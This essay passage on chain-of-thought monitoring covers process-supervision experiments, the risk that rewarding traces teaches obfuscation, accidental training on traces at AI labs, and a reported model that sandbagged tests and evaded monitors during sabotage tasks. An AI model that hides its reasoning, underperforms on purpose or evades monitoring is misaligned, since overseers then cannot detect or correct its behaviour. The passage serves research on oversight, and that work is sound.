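Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that models could use tokens with meanings people can't decode, but they expect pretraining on human language to prevent this. The small maze models can't be used to test that expectation because they had no such pretraining. Qwen3-8B was pretrained on human language, yet it learned to write irrelevant searches in plain English when researchers trained it to. Pretraining may make models more likely to write relevant steps, but later training can override that effect.

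It is also unclear how hard a task has to be before a model must write out its steps. DeepSeek V3 solved most of the equations in its test with only dots in place of written steps. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require a trace as models improve. For this reason, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) recommends measuring which dangerous things a model can do without a trace.

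### Rewarding correct steps

Process supervision was originally meant to produce sounder traces, and it seems an obvious way to do so. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared it with outcome-based training on mathematical word problems. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), they found that training on outcomes needed fewer labels but often produced "flaky" reasoning, while feedback on steps substantially reduced the errors in traces. Lightman and colleagues (2023) used people's judgements of individual steps to train a model to judge steps automatically. Kambhampati and colleagues note that interest in such models waned after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded without them.

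Palandye and colleagues tested the idea again with Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K word problems. They used GRPO with two rewards. The step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The answer reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems but examined the traces for only 45.

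| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Accuracy | Valid traces (out of 45) | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% | 18 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% | 27 | 84% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% | 10 | 64% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy, ten points above rewarding only the answer. But the model trained this way wrote the fewest valid traces, and fewer of its steps matched the reference than those of the model rewarded only for answers, even though its reward measured that match. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says that rewarding only the steps also gave traces with "higher step validity".

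With 45 questions, chance could explain the difference between 10 and 18 valid traces, but is unlikely to explain the difference between 10 and 27. The questions were also unusually hard. A third needed six or more steps, compared with 11% of the full test. The model trained only on step rewards wrote traces that differed from the reference length by 6.5 steps on average, and Palandye and colleagues found that it duplicated steps and contradicted itself. Perhaps it wrote sound traces for short problems but not for long ones.

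The gain in accuracy is easier to explain. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally produces the answer, so this kind of step reward also gives credit for a correct answer. In this experiment, which used a very small model on easy mathematics, step rewards raised accuracy, but the most valid traces came from adding a small reward for the answer.

Outcome-based training may improve traces somewhat even without a step reward. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* with the same small model and the same problems. They call a trace *coherent* if it has no identifiable error in its premises, rules or arithmetic, which is necessary for a valid trace but not sufficient. On problems that the model solved only after training, the share of coherent traces rose from 0% to about 85%.

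That 0% was inevitable, because the measure counts coherence only when the answer is right. Coherence also improved, to 96%, on problems the model solved both before and after training, which are a more informative comparison. Some of the improvement may be in formatting, since failing to put the answer in a box is one of the listed errors.

Samineni and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes traces more coherent without necessarily making solutions valid or correct. The caution is sensible, but their measure considers only correct answers, so it can't find coherent traces that end in wrong ones. GPT-4o, which did the marking, classified only 57.8% of a human-labelled test set correctly. Half of that set contained no errors, so labelling every example error-free would have been right about half the time.

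*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined a model's internal activations instead of its text. The researchers inserted one arithmetic error into a step and recorded how OLMo-2-1B represented it at 13 stages of outcome-based training. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 3.3 points, but the model's representation of the error didn't change. The result covers only one small model and one kind of error, but it fits the idea that rewarding answers mostly makes a model's existing good responses more frequent.

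Process supervision can also improve the steps without improving accuracy. After reinforcement learning, the swapped maze model was only half a point short of perfect accuracy on Wilson mazes, so valid traces could have raised its accuracy very little. In the question-answering experiments, fine-tuning on correct steps often led to lower accuracy than training on answers alone.

Nor does a reward for correct steps ensure that the answer uses them. The combined reward in the table has the form

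reward = λ × V(t) + (1 − λ) × C(a)

where V(t) is the share of correct steps in the trace, C(a) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and λ is the weight on steps. The first term depends only on the trace and the second only on the answer. Suppose two models both write "3 × 12 = 36" and "36 − 20 = 16" for the bakery problem, then answer 16. One copied the 16 from its trace, and the other worked it out again from the question. They earn the same reward, so the training doesn't favour the model that used its trace.

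A developer could directly train a model's answers to depend on its written reasoning by altering a step during training and rewarding the answer that follows from the altered step. But a model that learned to carry the error in "3 × 12 = 38" through to an answer of 18 would also have learned not to correct its own mistakes.

### Keeping rewards away from the trace

Rewarding a trace for good intentions is riskier than rewarding it for correct arithmetic. A program can check whether 3 × 12 is 36, but a grader has to infer intentions from signs, and the trace is one of the most informative. If the grader penalises traces that mention cheating, a model can get a higher reward either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The second possibility is the risk of obfuscation in the title of Baker and colleagues' paper. Baherwani and colleagues saw a harmless version when they penalised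 relevant text in one of Qwen3-235B's traces and the model learned to leave that trace almost empty.

Korbak and colleagues think process supervision could make models reason more safely, and they would accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in behaviour. They also point out that the same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training answers to look good may change the trace as well.

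In guidelines of 29 September 2026, OpenAI advised against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines don't cover deployment.

Developers have found it difficult to keep to this rule. Graders saw traces during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with its analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that, Anthropic reported, had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function. The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went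 unnoticed for a long time.

Hiding traces from graders doesn't ensure that the traces stay informative, but the outlook in March 2026 was encouraging. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which models had to reason under a constraint, such as avoiding a particular word. Outcome-based reinforcement learning made them more than ten times worse at this. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its long traces. A model that can't shape its trace on purpose should have trouble hiding anything in it.

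Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model controlled its trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Gizmodo quotes the model's system card as describing "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of coded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit the argument from necessity.

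OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the flagging system relied on the traces, part of the drop could come from less informative traces rather than better behaviour.

OpenAI's overview doesn't explain why monitorability fell. One possible reason is that Astra, according to Fortune (2026), uses looped transformers, which pass their vectors through the same layers several times. The extra depth could let a model do longer calculations without writing anything down, which would weaken the argument from necessity. The experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

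OpenAI still calls monitorability a core goal of its research, but says developers also need ways to audit models without the reasoning trace. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI later proposed limits for very capable systems and suggested that the test for passing the first limit should focus on monitorability. OpenAI bases this suggestion on its finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

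### Choosing among the options

Developers have at least five ways to handle traces, and they can combine most of them.

| Option | Main cost | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Leave traces unrewarded | No benefit from step rewards | Whether traces are valid, and whether they will stay readable |
| Train for legibility | Possibly lower accuracy | Whether the readable steps produced the answer |
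| Write a separate explanation | Extra text for every answer | How the model reached the answer |
| Check the output | A reliable checker for each kind of task | Whether the model cheated in a way that the checker misses |
| Test dependence | Extra runs, and access to the raw trace | Whether the steps are valid |

The case for leaving traces unrewarded rests mostly on the argument about incentives. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic exposed traces to graders in only part of the training, so they can't show what full exposure would do. Leaving them unrewarded is still the sensible default for monitoring, because a trace loses much of its value as evidence once a model has learned which traces earn rewards. Monitoring also requires extra computation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its monitoring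 system adds 20% to the computation being monitored. That system also inspects activations and tool use, so reading the traces accounts for only part of the added computation.

There is less evidence for training models to write legibly. Ding and colleagues' rewritten traces were worse training data than the originals, though the reordering may have caused this. A developer can measure readability without rewarding it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model score traces for legibility and for *coverage*, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. This takes few resources, but a clear and complete trace would get full marks even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. If traces do become unreadable, the roadmap for safety cases suggests training a second model to translate them,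 though someone would then have to check the translation.

A separate explanation avoids putting pressure on the trace. In the study of CoTemp traces, readers found summaries and explanations much clearer than raw traces. But in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati's experiment, summaries also increased misplaced trust. It is safer for an explanation to direct readers to facts they can look up, such as the two dates that decide the question about Thomas Wenski, than to recount how the model supposedly reasoned.

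Kambhampati and colleagues are right that, where a reliable checker exists, checking the output is the best way to find out whether an answer is correct. A program can confirm that a route leads through a maze without looking at the trace. Their advice is harder to follow when nobody can readily verify the answer, which they acknowledge is often the case for people who use these models. Checking the output also offers little protection against an agent that does damage on the way to a correct result.

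Anyone who wants to cite a trace as the reason for an answer needs to test whether the answer depends on it. Applying the four changes described earlier to 1,000 questions, with an unchanged control, takes 5,000 extra runs. This is practical for a sample but not for every answer, and the results apply only to the model and kind of task tested. Korbak and colleagues want researchers to develop such tests, among other measures, and the results could also supply the evidence that Kambhampati and colleagues say is missing.

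Outsiders can rarely run these tests on commercial models, because the providers hide the raw traces. OpenAI has begun to give a few outsiders access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six people from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will work inside the company for four months. They will assess four claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.
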